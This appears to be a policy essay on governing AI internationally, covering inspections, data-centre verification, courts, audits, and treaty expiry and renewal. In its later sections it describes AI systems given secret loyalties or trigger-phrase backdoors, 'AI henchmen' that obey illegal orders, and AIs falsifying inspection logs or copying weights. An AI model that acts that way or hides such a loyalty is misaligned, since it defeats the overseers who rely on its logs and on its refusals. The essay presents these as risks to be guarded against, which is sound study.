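The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes an inspection easy to start and gives the accused more protection once it begins. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

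It takes 31 votes to stop an inspection, so a state with 25 supporters on the Council would still have to let the inspectors in. If the treaty had required a majority to start an inspection, those 25 could have blocked it. The rule for stopping frivolous requests also protects small states from harassment, but only if 31 members agree that a request is harassment.

The inspectors can arrive in the country 12 hours after the accused state hears of the request. The host can then spend up to 108 more hours negotiating over the boundary of the site before it has to let them inside, while the inspectors watch the exits. Once they are in, the host can use *managed access* to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, lock away papers and log off its computers. It can insist that laboratory tests show only whether a banned chemical is present, so that a drug company doesn't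 have to reveal its formulas. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it has to make every reasonable effort to prove by other means that the room contains nothing illegal.

The host can also let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If 5 of 100 buildings contain illegal work and inspectors choose 20, the chance that they find at least one of the five is

1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 68%.

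That would deter many cheats while leaving four-fifths of the site private. The host can comment on the draft report, and its comments go to the Council with the final version. If the Council decides that the accuser abused its right, it can consider making the accuser pay.

By 2025 no OPCW member had ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser risks a counter-accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments do not use the procedure against a violator with a powerful patron. Wasil points out that the OPCW opened no official investigation after the United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. The United States has also weakened the procedure through a 1998 law that lets the president refuse any inspection he thinks might threaten national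 security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

### What an inspector would need to see in a data centre

An AI inspectorate could count computing much as the IAEA counts uranium:

computing unaccounted for = (number of chips × speed × time in use) − computing used by declared jobs.

Stricter limits on training runs require inspectors to see more of their members' secrets. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. A secret training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the proposed ban on superintelligence would permit, would use about 8% of that, so inspectors would need accurate records of nearly everything the chips did. Under Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, they could just count the chips, because this data centre would need more than six years to break the rule.

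In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) lists some of those secrets. Records of how chips are connected and used could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a company organises its training. He wants the monitoring system to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the host check what the inspectors kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

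Managed access for a data centre might look like this.

| Question | What the inspector must see | What can stay hidden | How the host could contest the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many chips are there? | A random sample of racks, and the electricity supply | What the chips are doing | A joint recount |
| Was a training run too large? | Tamper-evident logs of chip use | Code, data and model weights | A comparison with sealed duplicate logs |
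| Was the declared job the real one? | Whether a few randomly chosen steps give the declared result when repeated on a sealed computer | The steps themselves | A repeat on another country's equipment |
| Is the model dangerous? | The model's answers to test questions | How the company trained it | New tests by a second panel |

Random sampling works well for detecting large violations. If a tenth of the racks are running something forbidden and inspectors examine 50 at random, they will miss it about 0.5% of the time. But the host could stop the job when the inspectors arrived, so the inspectors would also need the logs. The last question in the table is the hardest because experts can disagree about whether a model's answers are dangerous, whereas chemists agree on what sarin is.

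The chemical timetable would be far too slow. The 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, so a cheat could start after hearing of the challenge and finish before the inspectors got in. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose continuously monitoring electricity use, chip sales and cloud services, with anomalies triggering inspections automatically. No government would have to make an accusation, which would avoid the problem of powerful patrons, but power would shift to whoever decided what counted as an anomaly.

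Automatic triggers would also lead to many false accusations. Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 training runs a year, of which two break the rules, and that the system catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful runs. It would flag about twelve runs a year, about ten of them lawful. If a flag led straight to a shutdown, most of the companies stopped would have done nothing wrong. The same system might be quite acceptable if flags led only to a closer look.

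Hiring people to take that closer look would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that could not afford such people would be tempted to borrow them from AI companies and from governments, as UNSCOM did with its technicians. An inspector who hoped to work for a company later might also hesitate to accuse it.

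Even with better equipment, countries would still have to decide how much doubt they can tolerate. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley fears a vicious circle with AI, in which a host afraid of spying restricts access, the other side becomes more suspicious and demands more access, and the host becomes more afraid. He suggests that a panel both sides trust should test the monitoring methods and publish how uncertain the results are.

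The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule for stopping inspections would have odd effects in the proposed AI bodies. If the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI had one vote each, stopping an inspection would take seven votes. The accuser and the accused could not vote, so all seven remaining founders would have to agree. On the two-member council of the draft superintelligence ban, nobody could stop an inspection of the United States or China. This might be the best rule for everyone else, but those two governments would have to accept it first.

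## Appeals, courts, audits and limits on officials

A government that objects to an inspection can argue its case before other governments and, as Iran has done, lock the inspectors out if it loses. If an AI authority dismisses an inspector or forbids a company to train a model, the inspector and the company have neither option. Both could take their own government to court, but they usually can't sue an international organisation, because its founding treaty gives it immunity from national courts.

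Immunity is sensible, because without it a judge in Vienna could order the IAEA to hand over its files on Iran, and a government that controlled its own judges could do much worse. But no other court has taken over the cases that immunity keeps out of national courts. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, settles disputes only between states. People who worked for international bodies have complained to the European Court of Human Rights, but it has mostly held that it lacked jurisdiction because nothing connected the organisation's act to a member state, according to the Council of Europe's *The Case-Law of the European Court of Human Rights on Employment Disputes*.

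In October 2010 UN peacekeepers from Nepal almost certainly brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The victims asked the UN for compensation, and in 2013 it declared their claims "not receivable". They sued in New York, where an appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, apologised that December, but the UN never accepted legal liability.

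Some organisations have less protection from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court decided in 2019 that the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies had only the immunity of a foreign government, which people can sue over its commercial dealings. An AI authority that sold access to its models might face similar lawsuits unless its treaty ruled them out. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, Forethought's proposed joint project, does not mention immunity. It also provides no appeal for a company that the project refuses permission to train, or for a country that loses its good standing.

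### Yassin Kadi and the Security Council's list

The Security Council sometimes acts directly against individuals. From 1999 it built up a list of people and organisations it associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and every UN member had to freeze the money of those listed. A committee of the Council's fifteen members chose the names, often relying on secret information from one government.

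On 19 October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a businessman in Saudi Arabia, and the European Union froze his assets in its member states. The European Court of Justice's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008) explains that nobody ever showed him the evidence. He couldn't sue the Security Council, so he sued the European institutions that had copied its list into European law. A lower court rejected his case in 2005, reasoning that the UN Charter prevails over European law, so the court could check the freeze only against the few rules that no treaty may override, such as the ban on torture.

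The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed on 3 September 2008. It said it would not review the UN's decision but could review the European regulation that carried it out. It also held that no treaty could excuse a European regulation from respecting basic rights. The judges accepted that a freeze has to come as a surprise, since anyone who knew about it in advance would move the money. But they held that the authorities should have given Kadi their reasons as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could answer them. The court annulled the freeze but left it in force for up to three months, partly because it might still prove justified.

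Kadi's money stayed frozen anyway, because the European Commission sent him a summary of the UN's reasons and listed him again within the three months. He sued again and won in July 2013, but the UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after his money had been frozen for eleven years.

The committee removed him through a new procedure. European governments had faced having to break either European law or the UN Charter, and in December 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson for this one list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the person seeking removal, and recommends whether to grant it. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all fifteen committee members reject it within sixty days or one of them refers it to the full Council. Before that, a single member could keep a name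 on the list indefinitely by withholding consent.

Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, counts 102 completed requests for removal from the sanctions list, of which the committee granted 71. People with strong cases are probably more likely to apply, so this 70% rate can't be extended to the whole list. The Ombudsperson asks only whether the evidence justifies a listing today, so some of those removed may have belonged on the list at first. But without the procedure, many of them would probably still be listed. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) records another removal in June 2025.

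The office has weaknesses. Malanjum, who held the post, complained that the office still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat and that a cash shortage was putting interviews at risk. In the two cases he completed over six months, seven governments never answered his requests for information. People on the Security Council's other sanctions lists cannot use the office.

Kadi could win in a European court because the sanctions depended on European banks, which had to obey European judges. A court would have similar leverage over an AI authority if national regulators carried out its licensing decisions. It would have much less leverage over an authority that switched chips off remotely, because the authority wouldn't need anyone in the court's country to act. Founders who want judges to be able to intervene therefore have a reason to leave enforcement to national governments, even if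 remote control would be faster.

The cost is uneven enforcement. Tridimas (2009), in *Terrorism and the ECJ*, explains that under the judgment UN resolutions bind only in international law and cannot override Europe's own standards for basic rights. If ten regional courts each claimed this power, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a justified ban, the chance that at least one would do so is

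1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the ban lapsed in even one place, a company could evade it by moving its training run there. In Kadi's case, the court prevented such a gap by giving the Commission time to act.

German judges found a way to limit this problem within Europe. In 1974 their constitutional court reserved the right to check European law against German basic rights, but in 1986 it agreed not to do so as long as the European courts protected those rights well enough. If an AI authority had its own good appeals tribunal, national courts might defer to that tribunal in the same way, and the tribunal's rulings would apply to every member at once.

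### How the United States removed José Bustani

The head of an authority may also need protection from its members. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In May 2000 its members renewed his term by acclamation, a year early. Less than two years later the United States set out to remove him.

Some of the American complaints were serious. Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, reports accusations that Bustani had mismanaged the budget and threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had formally complained to him. If he did use inspections to punish critics, he was abusing his power, and members need a way to stop that. Bustani said the financial trouble arose because Washington had kept the budget too small. In 2002 the OPCW could carry out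 only 55% of its planned inspections.

Bustani was also trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty while the Bush administration was building a case for war. According to the Sun Journal, his inspectors would have found nothing, which would have weakened that case. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, said in 2003 that Iraq was "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's job. Two former American officials disagreed, since the job included recruiting new members. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, Brazil's former foreign minister recalls Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, telling him privately that people in the administration did not want Bustani to stay. The motive is still disputed, but Iraq was very likely part of it.

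Bustani later challenged his dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a court for international staff. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records two votes on his future.

| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Council, 21 March | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28, or two-thirds of all members |
| Conference of all members, 22 April | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37, or two-thirds of those voting |

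Bustani survived the first vote and lost the second, although fewer than half of the 98 countries taking part supported his removal. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States, which paid 22% of the organisation's budget, had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Some countries may therefore have voted to remove him to protect the organisation's finances.

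The OPCW argued that Bustani's dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. In July 2003 the judges ruled that ending an official's contract early is an administrative act, even when an organisation's highest body does it for political reasons. They called the stated reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". They added that members might dismiss an organisation's head for grave misconduct, but only after he had been able to defend himself before an independent body. They awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, plus €50,000 for the harm done to him and €5,000 in costs.

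Bustani had not asked for his job back, and a successor already had it. The OPCW paid the €50,000 in damages. The United States funded 22% of the OPCW's budget, so its share would have been about €11,000. A government that wanted a more obedient inspector would willingly pay that. Court rulings can also take far longer than Bustani's did. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that in February 2026 the ILO tribunal ordered the World Trade Organization to pay two former deputy heads three months' salary, almost five years after the organization ended their contracts.

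A ruling does little to protect the authority's independence if it comes after the official has left office. The founders of an AI authority could instead let its head stay in office until an independent panel had heard the charges, though he could be suspended briefly in an emergency. They could also make members pay their dues a year or two in advance, so that no country could pressure the authority by threatening to withhold its next payment. Advance payment would matter even more for Intelsat for AGI than for the OPCW, because the United States would provide 52% of the founding capital.

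The judges also thought that fixed terms protect independence. Renewable terms protect it less well, because an inspector who wants a second term needs the votes of governments he inspects. A single term of perhaps seven years would be better, with a ban on seeking certain other posts immediately afterwards. In November 2025, for example, Argentina nominated the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, for UN Secretary-General, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that job. This is a conflict of interest even if Grossi favours no one.

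### Auditors, dissenters and a leader who controls the staff

The authority's own staff would have a chance to stop most abuses before they reached any court. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes detailed internal checks for an AGI project run by the US government. Any technician could halt a training run immediately, but keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal anonymously to a panel outside their chain of command by having someone else speak for them.

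One team would audit whether the project followed its own safety rules. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each new stage, because people who want to go ahead are tempted to understate the risk. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would then have to approve the stage by a supermajority.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed these checks to guard against accidents and haste, and leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope. Several of the checks look weaker if the danger comes from the project's own leader.

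| Check | How the leader could defeat it | What would make that harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any technician can halt training | Replace the one person who carries out halts | Inspectors from several countries who can also order a halt |
| Anonymous dissent | Choose the panel | Panel members whom other governments appoint |
| Separate risk estimates | Withhold data or reassign the sceptics | A right to the data and a duty to publish the estimates |
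| Internal audit | Dismiss the auditor | Dismissal only by the members, after a hearing |
| Board approval | Appoint allies, or train without asking | Staggered terms, and keys that the board holds |

American experience shows that the leader's methods are realistic. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an inspector general, a type of independent auditor inside US government agencies, carry out the audits. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them, because he could dismiss them again after giving Congress proper notice. The paper models its board partly on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Trump dismissed one of the commission's five members in June 2025 without giving a cause.

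Staggered terms would slow down a leader who obeyed the rules. If one seat on a five-member board fell vacant each year, he would need three years to appoint a majority of allies, which is a long time in AI development. This assumes that he cannot dismiss members.

Having several checks also helps less than one might expect if one person controls them all. If the auditors and the risk team would each miss 30% of serious abuses, and they worked independently, both would miss only 9%. But if there were a 20% chance that the leader controlled both teams and could make them miss everything, the overall chance of missing an abuse would be

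0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 ≈ 27%.

Hiring a third team under the same leader could never bring that figure below 20%.

The UN tried to address this in 1994 by giving the head of its internal oversight office a single five-year term and letting the Secretary-General dismiss him or her only for cause and with the General Assembly's approval. The office's annual report, *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026), counts 487 reports and 761 recommendations in 2025. Those figures show that the auditors are busy, but they are weaker evidence that the auditors restrain top officials. In 2010 the office's departing head, Inga-Britt Ahlenius, accused Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon of undermining her independence by blocking her choice of chief investigator. His staff replied that she had ignored the rules on considering women for the post. Whoever was right, the Secretary-General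 could interfere with an investigator's appointment even though he could not freely dismiss the head of the office.

Whistleblowers are a last resort if the auditors fail. Hastings-Woodhouse would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out made a catastrophe less likely, because the present American test, a "substantial and specific" danger, is hard to meet when experts disagree about AI. Employees of an international body might have no national law to rely on, because the organisation has legal immunity. Even seniority is not much protection. *Semi-Annual Review of ILO Administrative Tribunal Decisions* (Fauth, 2006) describes a director-level official at the UN's telecommunications agency who was harassed as a whistleblower. An AI authority could name officials in several member governments who were cleared to receive its secrets, so that a worried engineer could go to any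 of them without leaking anything to the public.

### When the staff are AI systems

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police officers deliberately moved slowly, and 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted to end martial law within three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, said the quick vote was possible partly because the troops had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

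A leader who wants to seize power usually needs many people to obey. Say that an illegal order needs twenty officers and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

If copies of a single AI model did all twenty jobs, they would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all twenty would obey would be close to 90%. But if developers had trained the model to refuse such orders, it would refuse in all twenty jobs. The model's training therefore matters far more than any one officer's.

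*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments and companies use AI agents that obey the law. Herbosch, Latsonas and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define these as systems that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. *Law-Following AI* contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which may be much readier than human government employees to follow unlawful orders. A human officer ordered to join a coup has to consider that he may go to prison if it fails. An article in Lawfare cites the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls this fear "a very powerful check". The article adds that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI henchman.

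*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. A few people inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to successors they helped to train. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or break into other people's computers. The paper recommends rules against AI helping with coups, audits that look for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent bodies.

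### Writing the AI's rules

Forethought's draft treaty includes a rule against an AI loyal to any single country or person. The rule is a good start, but an AI loyal to two countries, or to the company that built it, would still comply. The members would also have to vote to put the rule into the AI's constitution, since the treaty does not impose it directly.

A more useful rule might list what the AI must refuse to do no matter who asks. The list could include falsifying the logs that inspectors read, copying model weights to an unapproved site, locking members out of the computers, and training a successor without the required approvals. Auditors could test the AI by sending it thousands of fake orders, some apparently from the project's director, and counting how often it obeyed.

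Such tests would probably miss a secret loyalty. Somebody could train the model to obey him only after a secret phrase. If the phrase were four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be

10,000⁴ = 10¹⁶

possibilities, and auditors who tried a million a second would need about 300 years to test them all. They would therefore also need to see the training data, along with records of who had changed it.

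Telling the AI to follow the law has a different problem, because someone who seizes power can often change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. After that, a system that obeyed every valid statute would have obeyed his government. In an international authority, the equivalent would be a director rewriting the staff rules. Staff tribunals already partly guard against this. According to a report for the Council of Europe's tribunal, general principles of law rank above an organisation's internal rules, so a director cannot make an unfair dismissal lawful just by changing those rules. The AI's constitution could likewise rank the treaty above any instruction from the project's management.

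If a single official wrote the AI's constitution, he could hold the real power, for example by adding an exception for himself. The members can guard against this by dividing the work. One group could draft the rules, the members could approve and publish them, a second group could train the model, and auditors from several countries could check the result. Anyone who wanted a secret exception would then need accomplices at several stages. Specific prohibitions also leave less room for abuse than broad goals. No one can use "never falsify an inspection log" to make the AI do anything, whereas whoever interprets "protect the project's security" could use it to justify almost any order.

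No list of orders that an AI should refuse will cover every case, and an AI that refused too readily could prevent a legitimate leader from acting in an emergency. The AI could refuse a doubtful order and report it to the authority's appeals tribunal, which might have to rule within hours. This would give the tribunal's judges considerable power, but they would be less dangerous than a director with the same power because they could act only on disputes brought to them and could not give the AI orders of their own.

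## Expiry, renewal and withdrawal

Courts and auditors can make an authority follow its rules, but they are little help if the rules turn out to be wrong. The members then have to change the arrangement, end it or leave. They usually have four ways to do this, which differ in who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

| Route | Who has to act | If nobody acts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
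| Amendment | As many members as the treaty requires | The old rules continue | The UN Charter, where two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify a change |
| Review conference | Whoever convenes it, and then members who can agree on a change | The old rules continue | The NPT, every five years |
| Expiry unless renewed | Members who want to keep the arrangement | It ends | New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals |
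| Withdrawal | The member that wants to leave | It stays bound | North Korea's departure from the NPT |

Preventing an agreement is generally easier than reaching one. A country that benefits from the present rules will therefore be happy with amendments and review conferences, because it can keep those rules by refusing to agree to changes. Refusing doesn't preserve the rules if the arrangement has an expiry date, because the arrangement then ends unless countries agree to renew it.

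Drafters can also choose what happens if a body does not reach a decision. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, Western governments worried that Russia would veto any attempt to restore them. The resolution therefore provided that the sanctions would return thirty days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China could not veto their return, but they refused to recognise the sanctions, and the rule could not make them comply.

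### Reviews that changed little

Many smaller states disliked the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945. In a note on the negotiations, van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively conclude that the veto was close to inevitable. As a concession, the Charter put a proposal for a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955 if none had met by then. A majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could together call the conference, and no permanent member could veto that decision.

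In 1955 the UN General Assembly agreed to hold a conference to review the Charter "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to suggest a date. The committee never suggested one, and the conference has still not met. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked a change the conference proposed. The Charter's 75th anniversary in 2020 did not push governments towards structural change, according to a paper from the Global Governance Forum.

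The NPT gave its members a better opportunity to reconsider the treaty. Its first term ran for 25 years from 1970, after which a conference had to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The clause did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority.

Countries without nuclear weapons therefore had some leverage in 1995. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes how many of them feared that extending the treaty indefinitely would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Canada's proposal for an indefinite extension had 111 sponsors. Indonesia and thirteen other countries had a rival proposal. Malaysia wanted rolling periods of 25 years, which it argued would in practice keep the treaty going while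 giving members a regular legal occasion to judge the nuclear powers. Its delegate pointed out that two of those powers had 40,000 warheads between them, slightly more than in 1970.

The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided a vote by getting the delegates to agree by consensus that a majority for indefinite extension *existed*, as the Acronym Institute explains. Malaysia's delegate said a secret ballot would have produced a different result. That is possible, but it would have required at least 22 of the 111 sponsors to abandon their own proposal.

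In return for agreeing to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, the countries without nuclear weapons were promised that the nuclear powers would finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, negotiate an end to the production of bomb material, and face stronger reviews every five years. Governments signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force. They have not negotiated the treaty on bomb material, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The countries without nuclear weapons could complain about this, but they could no longer refuse to renew the treaty.

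Rolling periods might not have given them much more power, because a threat to refuse renewal is convincing only if those who make it could accept the result. The next decision would have come in 2020, and letting the treaty lapse would have freed their own neighbours to build bombs.

### How Intelsat's members renegotiated it

Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill models his proposed AGI project, is a rare case of a dominant country giving up control through a renegotiation it had promised at the start. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's history.

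President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race after the Soviet Union put a man in orbit in April 1961. The United States led in communications satellites, but the telephone company AT&T seemed likely to build the first international system, which would have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress therefore authorized a new company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat.

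Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States started with 60.1%. New members could get at most 17% in total, which would reduce everyone else's share proportionally, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (The figures do not quite fit together, since 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. Histories of Intelsat often give the starting share as 61%, which would make the minimum 50.6%.)

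Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

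The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would let Europe negotiate better terms later. But the American negotiators wanted speed and control over the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite, and they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

The agreements obliged the United States to convene talks on a permanent treaty. The talks began in February 1969, the year the system achieved global coverage, and spanned three conferences. Delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

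| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American share of the votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible through a set procedure |
| Body where each country has one vote | None | An assembly of all member states |

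The United States held a majority of the votes in Intelsat for eight and a half years, including four years of renegotiation. It kept its votes during the talks, so it could have benefited from dragging them out. It probably gave way because it had created Intelsat to win other countries' goodwill in the Cold War. It also needed those countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

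Competition then reduced Intelsat's importance. Domestic satellite systems appeared in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Prices fell, the Cold War ended, and the richer members lost interest in running the system together. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

An AGI project might not follow the same path. Intelsat's members could eventually build or buy alternatives, whereas members of an AGI project would have promised not to. Anyone who captured Intelsat would have gained control of telephone calls and television pictures, which are valuable but can't be used to disarm an army. Forethought also acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control if it expected its dominance to grow.

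### An interim treaty for AGI

MacAskill suggests that any major new institution for governing superintelligence should be explicitly temporary, with a clause requiring its members to reauthorize it after a set period. His draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, published by Forethought, is an interim arrangement. The deadline for its members to make definitive arrangements is five years after they develop AGI or 2045, whichever comes sooner.

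The reason for waiting, which MacAskill and Hadshar give in their note for Forethought, is that nobody yet knows how to design a good world government. People will do it better after more thought, with help from AGI and superintelligence. This is a strong argument against making the first arrangement permanent, but it puts the negotiations at a time when the partners may have little to bargain with. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion might bring a period in which the economy doubled every year. If only the strongest member grew that fast, its economy would be

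2⁵ = 32

times larger after five years, while its partners' economies stayed the same size.

The draft also does not specify what happens if the talks produce nothing. The interim rules would presumably continue, and the United States could keep its majority by blocking every amendment. Intelsat's interim terms also continued during its talks, but American dominance was shrinking at the time.

Another weakness is how the five years begin. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived, but the draft leaves open who would appoint the committee. A member that liked the interim terms could appoint experts who kept finding that AGI had not yet arrived. The 2045 date limits this delay but could still be many years away.

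A better treaty would penalize whoever benefits from the interim rules if negotiations deadlocked. If the members had not agreed by the deadline, the American share of the votes could fall automatically to 40%, the level it fell to in 1973, and the project could lose permission to train a more capable model. This would give the United States a reason to negotiate. But the partners would have to be able to enforce these penalties, which is one purpose of the split keys and shut-off switches.

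The members could also start talking earlier. Forethought summarises another of MacAskill's ideas, an international convention that would meet once AI passed certain ability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while governments drafted treaties. Intelsat's members needed four years for a much easier subject, so a month would be enough only if governments arrived with nearly finished drafts.

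### Preparing for the day a pause ends

Expiry dates are harder to use when the treaty restrains a race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a limit on the computing used for AI training should end. Finke argues that governments will care about this before they sign, and that proposals for such limits have given it little attention. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined and that none of them can switch off another's chips.

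None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed defined when its purpose would be achieved and it could end. Their exit provisions mainly cover withdrawal by dissatisfied members. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to reduce their nuclear arsenals, had a 15-year term that could be extended five years at a time, and either side could leave on six months' notice. New START, from 2010, had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years, and leaving required three months' notice.

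The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending its limits on missiles and warheads even though the weapons were as dangerous as before.

Finke would rather end a pause when AI has become safe enough to develop. In his view, a good condition for ending it should, in order of importance, track the real danger, leave governments some freedom, be easy to verify and have precedents. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to the danger. Conditions that track the danger more closely have other problems. If the pause ended after several years without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could cause one. If a council of experts had to approve ending it, governments might disagree with the council about which risks mattered.

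He therefore recommends a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. This resembles the ozone agreements, in which governments promised research in 1985 and accepted binding limits two years later, except that the AI limits would apply from the start.

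Finke's plan gives governments time to settle a question they cannot answer today. But a government that wanted to resume the race would only have to reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke warns that AI developers who expect a pause to lapse would use the time to prepare.

Navies did this in the 1930s. A 1930 treaty barred Britain, the United States and Japan from starting new battleships until the end of 1936. Britain began building two on 1 January 1937. Japanese designers had been working since 1934 on the *Yamato*, a ship almost twice as heavy as the naval treaties allowed.

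For example, suppose three rivals, A, B and C, are under a pause on large training runs that will lapse on 1 January 2032. A data centre for the next generation of AI takes a year to build, and the pause does not forbid building one. Suppose also that preparing lowers a rival's payoff by 1, being a year ahead of both others raises it by 6, and being a year behind the leader lowers it by 10. A's payoffs are as follows.

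| A's choice | Neither rival prepares | At least one rival prepares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 6 − 1 = 5 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | −10 |

A does better by preparing in both cases. The same is true for B and C, so all three prepare and each pays 1 for no advantage. Even if a lead were worth nothing, A should still prepare if it saw more than a 10% chance that at least one rival would. If the two rivals decide independently, a chance of just over 5% for each is enough. Once a government has an expensive data centre standing idle, it also has a new reason to vote against renewing the pause.

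The result changes if the pause continues unless two of the three countries vote to end it. If this rule cuts the chance of a lapse to 5%, being ahead or behind matters only one time in twenty, but preparing still lowers a country's payoff by 1.

| A's choice | Neither rival prepares | At least one rival prepares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 0.05 × 6 − 1 = −0.7 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 |

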